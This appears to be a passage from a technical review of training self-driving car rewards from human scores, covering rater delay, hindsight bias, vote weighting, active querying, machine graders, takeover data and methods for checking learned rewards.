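If the correct label changes every ten seconds, 5% of all labels are wrong, and if it changes every two seconds, 25% are. A fault that lasts less than half a second is never labeled bad, and whatever the car does next gets the bad labels instead. For example, if a car passes far too close to a cyclist for three frames and then steers away, the instructor's "bad" is applied to the steering away.

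These mistakes differ from random flips because they all occur next to a change and depend on its direction. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's networks received two screenshots taken half a second apart, which is enough to show which way a car is drifting. A network trained on late labels could therefore learn that a car just outside its lane and moving out is doing well, and that a car just inside its lane and coming back is doing badly.

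The delay does limited harm to lane keeping. A two-second departure still produces 20 bad labels, but they arrive half a second late. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces the penalty's weight to 0.9⁵, or 59% of what it should be, but the car still does better by staying in its lane. The delay is more serious in the cyclist case, because the penalty falls on the correction itself.

The usual remedy is to move the labels back in time. Wang and colleagues moved the spoken remarks in their experiment back by a fixed delay, which is only right on average. If the instructor takes 0.3 seconds to react to an obvious mistake and 0.7 seconds to react to a doubtful one, moving every label back by 0.5 seconds leaves two frames wrong at each change. Warnell and colleagues instead spread each score over the moments it might refer to, which avoids relying on a single delay but blurs the boundary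 between good and bad driving.

Engineers can measure an instructor's delay by having her label simulated drives in which they know when the car crossed each line. They could also discard the frames around every change in her labels, but the network learns where the lane ends from those frames. When scores aren't needed live, letting people pause and replay a recording is simpler.

### Raters who know what happens next

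Waymo's raters can move back and forth through a 20-second recording, so reaction time isn't a problem for them. But the rating tool also gives them information the planner doesn't get. Xu and colleagues describe a display with a map, labels on all the other road users, and what those road users did after the critical moment.

A label may reveal a pedestrian who is barely visible in the camera images. If raters give a trajectory a lower score because of her, the planner is trained on two scenes that look nearly identical but have different scores, and its input doesn't explain the difference. This acts as noise in training even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Waymo reduces the problem by having raters choose a moment when the critical event is already visible to the cameras, although other important things in the scene may not be.

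Knowing the future causes a more dangerous error. Suppose 20 recordings look the same at the critical moment, with a van parked at the side of the road. In one of them, a child then runs out from behind the van. Raters who have seen what happens might give these grades:

| Trajectory | 19 recordings without a child | 1 recording with a child | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
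| Slow down | 9, for needless braking | 10 | 9.05 |

A planner trained on these grades learns to keep its speed and hits a child at one van in 20. A rater who had seen only the camera images up to that moment would probably have given a lower grade for keeping speed in all 20 recordings, because a careful driver slows down when she can't see what is behind a van.

Judging by results can work if the penalties are large enough. If hitting the child scored −1,000, keeping speed would average about −40, and the planner would slow down. Hindsight is harmful here because the lowest score is 0, so one disaster can't outweigh many small deductions for caution. Small datasets make this worse. Waymo has released grades for only 479 moments, and a planner's training data might include a few parked vans and no child.

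Raters could instead grade the trajectories before they see what happens. *PSI* (2021), a dataset about encounters with pedestrians, collected judgements in roughly this way. People watched 196 videos and used what had happened so far to estimate, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car. Waymo could stop the recording at the critical moment, ask for grades, then play the rest and ask again. Any difference between the two grades would show how much hindsight had affected them.

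Another option is to show raters only the information the program receives. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared trajectories on the same simplified overhead view that the ranking program was based on. This makes the comparison fair, but raters can no longer notice what the simplified view leaves out, such as an unlabelled flock of birds.

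### Adding raters and weighing their votes

When several people score the same drive, their random mistakes partly cancel, and the standard error of the average varies inversely with the square root of the number of raters. Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDrive*, went from 13 raters to 21 and calculate that this reduced the standard error by 21%. Halving it would have taken 52.

For good-or-bad labels, a majority vote works better than an average. However many people label the dusk frames, the average label in the lane stays at 0.2, because each person is wrong 40% of the time. A vote reduces the errors, but it removes a smaller share of them where labels are worse. With three raters, the share of wrong labels falls from 5% to 0.7% by day, but only from 40% to 35% at dusk. Getting the dusk errors down to 5% would take about 65 raters, so it would be much cheaper to give one rater a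 brighter picture.

These figures also assume the raters make mistakes independently. If they all miss the same faded lane marking, a unanimous vote is still wrong.

Engineers can give reliable raters more weight. If a rater's labels are wrong with probability p, and errors are independent and equally common in both directions, the best weight for her vote is

weight = log((1 − p) / p)

The vote of a rater who is wrong 5% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and the vote of one who is wrong 40% of the time gets 0.41, so one rater of the first kind outvotes seven of the second. A program can estimate these error rates without knowing the right answers, by checking how often each rater agrees with the others. For driving, the program would need separate estimates for day and dusk.

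For numerical grades, the equivalent step is to correct for strictness, for example by subtracting each rater's average grade. This is safe only if raters grade similar scenes. If one rater mostly sees bad weather and awkward junctions, her low average may reflect worse driving rather than strictness, and subtracting it would then make that driving look better than it was.

### Writing down what counts

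A good rubric reduces disagreement between raters, which leaves less to average out. Clarke's review of earlier commercial driving tests supports this, as do Hagge's results. One test in which examiners scored everything throughout the drive had a correlation of 0.65 between raters. Another, which concentrated on a few important skills and became the model for California's new test, had correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. The two results came from separate studies, so the rubric may not explain the whole gap.

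Some qualities are hard to define in written guidelines. For *AlignDiff* (2023), which trained simulated bodies to move in ways that people had described, three annotators judged the same 100 pairs of videos. They agreed well on attributes with detailed guidelines but less well on "humanness", which the paper attributes to its abstract nature and to people's differing criteria. Scores for "natural" driving are likely to have the same problem.

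A rubric can also lead people to agree on the wrong thing. Baughan and Sexton compared test records with accident reports from about 30,000 newly qualified drivers. Men who had passed with more minor faults didn't report more accidents. A link appeared only after adjusting for age, mileage and night driving, because drivers with many faults tended to drive less. TRL's *Equality in the driving test* notes that men pass Britain's practical test more often than women but have a higher risk of injury collisions after passing. Examiners can judge faults reliably and still miss much of what makes a driver dangerous. Raters of automated driving work from short clips, so they are even less able to judge rare risks.

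For that reason, it may help to combine human feedback with another source of information. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, trained programs on Atari games and simulated highway driving, using a rough hand-written reward together with a person's occasional corrections. They argue that the two are usually wrong in different situations, and report that each helped make up for the other's errors. The person supplied better actions rather than scores, but the idea should carry over to scores. For example, an instructor's poor view at dusk wouldn't affect a measured distance to the lane edge.

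### When raters want different things

Raters can also disagree because they want different things from a drive. PersonaDrive describes passengers by how urgent their trip is and how much rough driving they tolerate. Suppose half the raters give a brisk ride 9 and a gentle one 5, and the other half do the opposite. Both rides average 7, so the reward model would rate them equally, even though every rater prefers one by four points. A dull compromise that everyone rates 7.5 would score higher than either.

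Asking raters to score the same trajectories again can help separate differences in taste from noise. If raters nearly always agree with their own scores a month later but often disagree with each other, most of the disagreement is stable. It may still come from reading the rubric differently, so researchers should also ask for reasons. Two raters might mark down the same trajectory, one because it was slow and the other because it was too close to a cyclist. Researchers should treat that case differently from one where two raters made opposite guesses about a blurry picture.

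Models of rater reliability are risky here because they treat disagreement with the majority as error. If two raters in ten cycle to work and consistently mark down close passes, the model will classify them as unreliable and give their scores less weight, even though those scores may be the most informative in the dataset.

How engineers should handle a stable difference between raters depends on who bears the consequences. Passengers can reasonably choose between a brisk ride and a gentle one, so the car can learn a separate reward for each and offer a setting. Passengers shouldn't choose how much room to leave a cyclist, because the cyclist takes the risk and has no say in the setting. Somebody has to decide that distance openly and answer for it, and nobody would be deciding it if the car learned it from an average of raters' scores.

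## Can human scoring be scaled up?

Hiring more raters has limited value because most driving is uneventful, and a reward model learns little from another hour of it. Engineers have therefore tried to get useful scores with less human labour by choosing which driving people see, training models to grade in people's place, and collecting the takeovers that drivers make anyway. These methods make it harder to tell whether the reward still reflects what people want.

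### More than 3,000 clips for one rare event

Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving for rare situations and found them in 0.03% of the distance. If the same share applies to 20-second clips, a rater would have to watch about 3,300 random clips, or more than 18 hours of driving, to find one rare situation. An instructor who labelled 30,000 random frames, as many as in the racing game, would see only about nine that showed rare situations.

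Waymo's automatic search cut the 18 hours to about a minute, because reviewers kept roughly one in three of the clips it found. The search applies rules to labels that Waymo's software has already attached to each recording, such as the positions and paths of other road users. These rules pick out events like a person in uniform directing traffic or a car cutting in aggressively. The search also uses the language model Gemini to find unusual objects.

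A search like this finds only the events that somebody thought to describe, and its rules work only if the car's software detected the hazard. The reviewers looked only at the 0.1% of driving that the search kept, so nobody counted the rare events in the other 99.9%. The true share of rare events may be well above 0.03%, and the missing ones probably include some that the software handles worst.

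### Where the reward model is least reliable

A reward model predicts human scores most accurately for driving that resembles what people have already scored. Reinforcement learning then trains the car to drive in whatever way gets the highest predicted scores, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong.

Suppose the car can choose among 100 manoeuvres that people would all score 0. If people have scored similar driving, the predicted scores might be off by about 0.1, and the highest prediction would be about 0.25. If nobody has scored anything similar, the predicted scores might be off by about 1, and the highest would be about 2.5. A car offered both kinds would pick an unfamiliar manoeuvre because of an error in its predicted score. With too few labels, such errors also occur on familiar roads, as in the racing-game test with a fifth of the labels.

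*Active querying* directs people's effort to these weak spots by asking for scores where the predictions are least certain. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, used an early form of it to teach a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a box. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives every prediction a margin of error. The margin grows as a new grasp becomes less like the grasps a person has rated. With one rated grasp, and scores scaled so that a completely unfamiliar grasp has an uncertainty of 1, the formulas are:

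similarity = exp(−distance² / (2 × range²))

predicted score = similarity × rating / (1 + noise²)

uncertainty² = 1 − similarity² / (1 + noise²)

The distance is the difference between the fingertip forces in the two grasps, and the range determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The noise is the typical random error in the person's ratings. If the noise is 0.1, the uncertainty is about 0.1 for a grasp with the same forces as the rated one and about 0.6 for a grasp with a similarity of 0.8.

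The program requests a rating only if

uncertainty / noise > λ

Daniel and colleagues set λ (lambda) to 3 on the real robot, so in this example the program would request a rating for the second grasp but not the first. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and made the result only moderately worse.

The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials. After every 15 attempts, the program picked the grasp most likely to beat the best one rated so far. If that grasp's score was uncertain enough, the robot repeated it for the person to rate. The robot learned a stable grasp that kept the box the right way round in all three trials, with only 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed the most because a thumb joint broke partway through, so the robot had to try unfamiliar grasps and requests for ratings rose sharply. Requests should rise similarly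 when a car first drives in snow.

Cars are harder because the robot's reward depended only on its fingertip forces, and grasps with similar forces usually deserve similar ratings. Two camera images that differ by only a few pixels can deserve very different scores if one of them shows a child's head above a parked car. A shadow can also change thousands of pixels without affecting the right score. Ordinary neural networks also give no margin of error for the scores they predict. Engineers can train several reward models on the same scores and ask people about the drives where the models disagree, but the models may all make the same mistake about something none of them has seen.

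Daniel and colleagues' program also favoured promising grasps when choosing which ones people should rate. This is a good way to catch overrated behaviour, because people rate what the learner is about to pursue. But if a reward model wrongly predicts a low score for an emergency swerve, a program like this may never ask anyone to rate it. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used the same kind of model as Daniel and colleagues but had people compare trajectories instead of rating them.

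### Who taught the machine grader?

A machine grader could score far more driving than any team of raters, but its scores are only as good as the labels behind them. DriveCritic (Song et al.) is a vision-language model trained to pick the better of two trajectories. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) presents a model trained to grade one trajectory at a time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda et al., 2025) presents a program that adds rewards to recorded driving. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) uses a general-purpose model to compare cars in a racing game.

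| Grader | Where its judgements came from | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| DriveCritic, by Song and colleagues | An assumption for 2,626 training pairs and GPT-5 for 1,938 | 76% of 1,166 pairs |
| DriveReward, by Chen and colleagues | The PDMS formula, a rule about the route, and the model Qwen3.5 | None reported |
| Risk labels, by Asodia and colleagues | A hand-written formula | About 65% of 1,315 frames |
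| GPT-4.1, used by Ma and colleagues | General training and a description of the task | 74% of pairs |

None of the four learned mainly from people's scores of driving. Yang and colleagues describe DriveCritic as trained on human preferences, but all the human judgements are in its test set, for which one researcher chose between a human driver's path and an alternative. For training pairs that involved a trade-off between lane keeping and progress, the team assumed the human driver's path was better. GPT-5 labelled the other training pairs, following instructions based on the researcher's guideline, and it agreed with the researcher's test labels 82% of the time.

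### Good driving or human driving?

DriveCritic's 76% agreement is much higher than the 41% for EPDMS, the extended rule-based score, and the 55% for GPT-5 without the detailed instructions. But the comparison is unfair to EPDMS, because Song and colleagues collected pairs of a kind that it tends to get wrong.

A more serious problem is that the researcher preferred the human's path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, or 78%. A program that could recognise the human's path and always chose it would therefore beat DriveCritic, even if it couldn't judge driving. DriveCritic's input doesn't identify the human's path, but more than half of its training labels reward it for picking that path. The alternatives all come from a fixed set of paths, which may make them easy to spot. Testing DriveCritic on pairs of machine-made paths, with a person choosing the better one, would show how much it relies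 on recognising the human's.

DriveCritic's preferred trajectory also changed in 18% of the pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories. Its input covers only one moment, so it can misjudge a traffic light that is about to change. They suggest using DriveCritic to guide reinforcement learning, but they didn't train a planner with it.

Ma and colleagues give a better idea of how close a machine can come to human judgement, because they also measured how often people agree with each other. Ten people who knew the game Gran Turismo 7 each compared 20 to 30 pairs of cars, and they agreed with one another 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74% of the time when it had numerical driving data as well as video, but only 63% of the time with video alone, which is all the people used. The model was weak at judging from pictures, which is the main thing human scorers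 were supposed to add, but GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025 and newer models may do better.

GPT-4.1's comparisons were part of a larger system that ran in four rounds. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward formulas, the researchers trained cars on five of them, and GPT-4.1 picked the best car. A person who had watched that car drive then wrote a comment to guide the next round. In all ten runs, the final car stayed within set limits for touching other cars and leaving the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, the final car stayed within those limits in only three of ten runs.

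### A model that copies the formula

Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the car maker Xiaomi took scenes from NAVSIM and gathered several trajectories for each, including deliberately bad ones. A simulator computed the parts of the PDMS for every trajectory. A rule checked whether the trajectory ended near the recorded driver's path, and Qwen3.5 scored it 0 if it ran a red light, 0.5 if it crossed a solid line and 1 if it did neither. They trained DriveReward, a model with a billion parameters, to predict all these labels from a single front-camera image, the car's speed and the planned path.

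A model trained to predict the PDMS needs no labelled objects or maps after training, so its main advantage is that it can grade driving where the PDMS can't be computed. But it learns a hand-written formula, including the formula's mistakes. If the training labels give full marks to a plan that drives through a flock of birds, the model learns to give such plans full marks too. It might still treat the birds as an obstacle because they resemble other obstacles, but nothing in its training encourages this.

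Chen and colleagues then used DriveReward to further train a planner that had learned by imitation. They tested the planner on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated drives in CARLA.

| Reward used in further training | Driving score | Drives completed successfully | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| PDMS as predicted by DriveReward | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| PDMS from the formula | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
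| PDMS from the formula, plus DriveReward's route and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The gain from 40.2 to 51.4 is large, especially since DriveReward wasn't trained on this simulator. The formula did even better, as expected if the model is an imperfect copy of it. The formula also did better on NAVSIM, where further training on the predicted scores improved two of the planners about half as much as training on the formula did.

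Comfort fell by more than half with the predicted scores and further with the formula. The PDMS includes comfort, but Chen and colleagues note that nearly every trajectory in their data gets full marks for it, so the comfort term probably gave the planner little reason to drive smoothly. Passengers scoring the rides would presumably have noticed the drop in comfort.

### Adding rewards to old recordings

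Car makers have huge archives of recorded driving, and *offline reinforcement learning* can train a policy on recordings without any new driving. But it needs a reward for every frame, which the recordings usually lack. Asodia and colleagues, at the University of Surrey, tried to supply "human-aligned" rewards for approaching pedestrian crossings. In their formula, the reward depends on whether the scene is risky:

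reward in a risky scene = −a × speed² / (distance to pedestrian) − (penalty for a collision) − b × (change in speed)²

reward in a safe scene = c × speed − b × (change in speed)²

The constants a, b and c are weights. A program labels the scene risky if it detects a pedestrian on the road, a crossing hidden by traffic, or a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view. The only human judgement involved is the researchers' choice of formula.

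One annotator labeled 1,315 frames from real Audi recordings as safe or unsafe, to test whether the program's warnings matched a person's judgment of risk. The program flagged 29% of the frames the annotator had called unsafe and 24% of those the annotator had called safe, so its warnings were almost unrelated to the annotator's labels. Marking every frame safe would have matched those labels 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the program.

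In one frame, the program found a pedestrian whom the annotator had missed behind a road sign. In another, the program missed a pedestrian in plain view, possibly because of road markings under the person's feet. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because it used little data and only one annotator.

They also trained cars on simulated recordings with these rewards. They tested the best method 100 times in each of six versions of a crossing scene, and the car got through safely in 91% to 100% of runs. But the same method succeeded in 85% to 99% of runs when they used the simulator's own rewards for half the recordings and zeros for the rest. Since the car learned the task almost as well without half its rewards, its success is weak evidence of the labels' quality.

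### What a takeover leaves out

Takeovers take no extra labour to collect, and they also help find rare events. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had 11,162 takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each with the 30 seconds before and after it. By comparison, Waymo's raters graded driving at 1,984 moments.

However, a takeover doesn't show how serious the problem was. In Ren and colleagues' data, 36% of takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% avoiding obstacles. One driver intervened because the car was about to miss a right turn, and another because it wasn't leaving enough room for a sanitation worker, but each counts as one takeover. Drivers also sometimes intervene when the car's plan is fine.

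A takeover doesn't show when the car's mistake began either. Ren and colleagues treated the six seconds before each takeover as suspect. If the mistake began two seconds before the driver reacted, four seconds of acceptable driving are marked as suspect. If it began eight seconds before, the first two seconds of the mistake count as good driving. Copying the driver's correction doesn't solve this, because the car would learn to react as late as the driver did.

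Their method therefore uses takeovers to revise the training examples, in four steps.

1. For each moment, a program builds a set of candidate paths. It copies the driver's correction but starts it 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and it adds the car's own plans with random variations.
2. A scoring network learns to rank the candidates. In normal driving, it learns to favour whichever is closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, that lesson gets a tenth of its usual weight, and a second loss lowers the score of the recorded path relative to the alternatives.
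3. If a candidate from those six seconds scores more than 0.1 above the recorded path, it replaces that path as the example to imitate. This happened for about a third of them.
4. The planner learns by imitation from the revised examples.

The second loss in step 2 is

loss = log(1 + exp(score of the recorded path − average score of the alternatives))

where the average is one that gives extra weight to high scores. If the recorded path scores 1 point above the average, the loss is 1.31, and if it scores 1 point below, the loss is 0.31. Training therefore favours the alternatives without anyone having to say which of them is right.

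Ren and colleagues tested the planner in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers, in which the surrounding traffic followed its recorded paths. Its success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, which means it succeeded in about 63 more scenes. Plain imitation of the takeover recordings reached 75.3%.

They also tried using the scoring network directly as a reward, but the success rate was only 77.3%. They suggest that the planner's paths drifted away from those the network had learned to score, which made its scores unreliable. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the general problem with learned rewards. Using the network only to choose among prepared candidates limited how far the planner could exploit its errors.

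The size of the improvement is less certain than the main result suggests. With three early copies of each correction instead of five, the success rate was 75.9%, barely better than plain imitation. The success checks Ren and colleagues list cover collisions and invalid outputs, so a car that missed its turn could apparently still pass, even though navigation was the most common reason for takeovers.

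Raters could add information that the takeovers lack by watching each recording and marking when the mistake began and how serious it was, or that the takeover was unnecessary. Watching all 11,162 one-minute recordings once would take one person 186 hours, or less than five weeks of full-time work. The ratings would still miss any danger that the driver didn't notice.

### Checking a reward without an answer key

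Engineers learn a reward because they can't write down the true one, so they have nothing definitive to check the learned reward against. Daniel and colleagues, who faced this problem with their robot hand, sorted its grasps after training into failures, stable grasps that turned the box, and good grasps. These categories had played no part in the learning. Similar checks are possible for cars, but each can miss something.

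The usual check compares the reward model's predictions with *held-out scores*, which are human scores kept out of its training. Average accuracy can hide the failures that matter most. If rare events make up 0.03% of frames, a model that is wrong about every rare event can still be right on 99.97% of frames. Engineers should measure accuracy on rare events separately, and hold out whole roads instead of random frames. Even then, the held-out scores will contain any bias the raters have.

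Accuracy on held-out examples also may not carry over to the choices a policy faces, because telling good plans from bad ones is easier than finding the best of several good plans. DriveReward's collision predictions matched the formula for 81% of its test trajectories. But when it chose among four plans from an already strong planner, it raised average PDMS by only 0.2 points, while always choosing the best plan would have added 2.7.

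Another check is whether the reward ranks whole drives as people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this purpose, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives its formula. People compare pairs of drives, a program compares the returns of the same drives, and then

coefficient = (A − D) / √((A + D + R) × (A + D + H))

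Here A is the number of pairs that the reward ranks the same way as people do, and D is the number it ranks the opposite way. R is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and H is the number tied only in people's judgments. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose people choose a winner in 100 pairs. If the reward ranks 70 of them the same way, ranks 20 the opposite way and gives equal returns for 10, the coefficient is 50 / √(100 × 90), or 0.53.

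The coefficient takes little compute because engineers can calculate it before training a car. But Ma and colleagues found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict comfortably better than chance which of two rewards would produce the preferred car. Their own system collected at most 40 in a run, so they doubt that using the coefficient to filter rewards helped much.

If people compare only single drives, the coefficient can't show whether the penalty for a crash is large enough. Rewards learned from rankings have the same limit. The original definition avoids this limit by also letting people compare probability distributions over drives, so they can answer questions about risk.

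*Crash counts* are valuable because they don't depend on the reward model. However, good drivers have so few serious crashes that measuring the rate takes a huge amount of driving. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres, engineers would need about three million kilometres without a crash. Simulators reduce the road testing needed, but only for the kinds of crash they reproduce.

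A low crash count can also come from a car that hardly drives. In Asodia and colleagues' hardest crossing test, one policy had no collisions in 100 runs but ran out of time in 58. Ma and colleagues had to count time off the track as well as contact with other cars, because some of their cars gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

Finally, engineers can test the reward on *drives that have an obvious ranking*, as in the crash-or-park test that most of the older hand-written rewards failed. A car that stops for a pedestrian should get a higher return than one that doesn't, and a car that arrives should get a higher return than one that circles the block. These tests need only a few simulated drives, and failures are easy to interpret.

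A reward can be right about clear-cut cases and still be poor at everything in between. Asodia and colleagues had a small vision-language model label their simulated recordings, giving it similar scenes with known rewards as examples. The model reliably separated clearly safe moments from clearly dangerous ones but did worse on more complex cases. With one learning method, cars trained on its labels hit something in up to 40% of runs, compared with at most 10% for cars trained on the hand-written formula.
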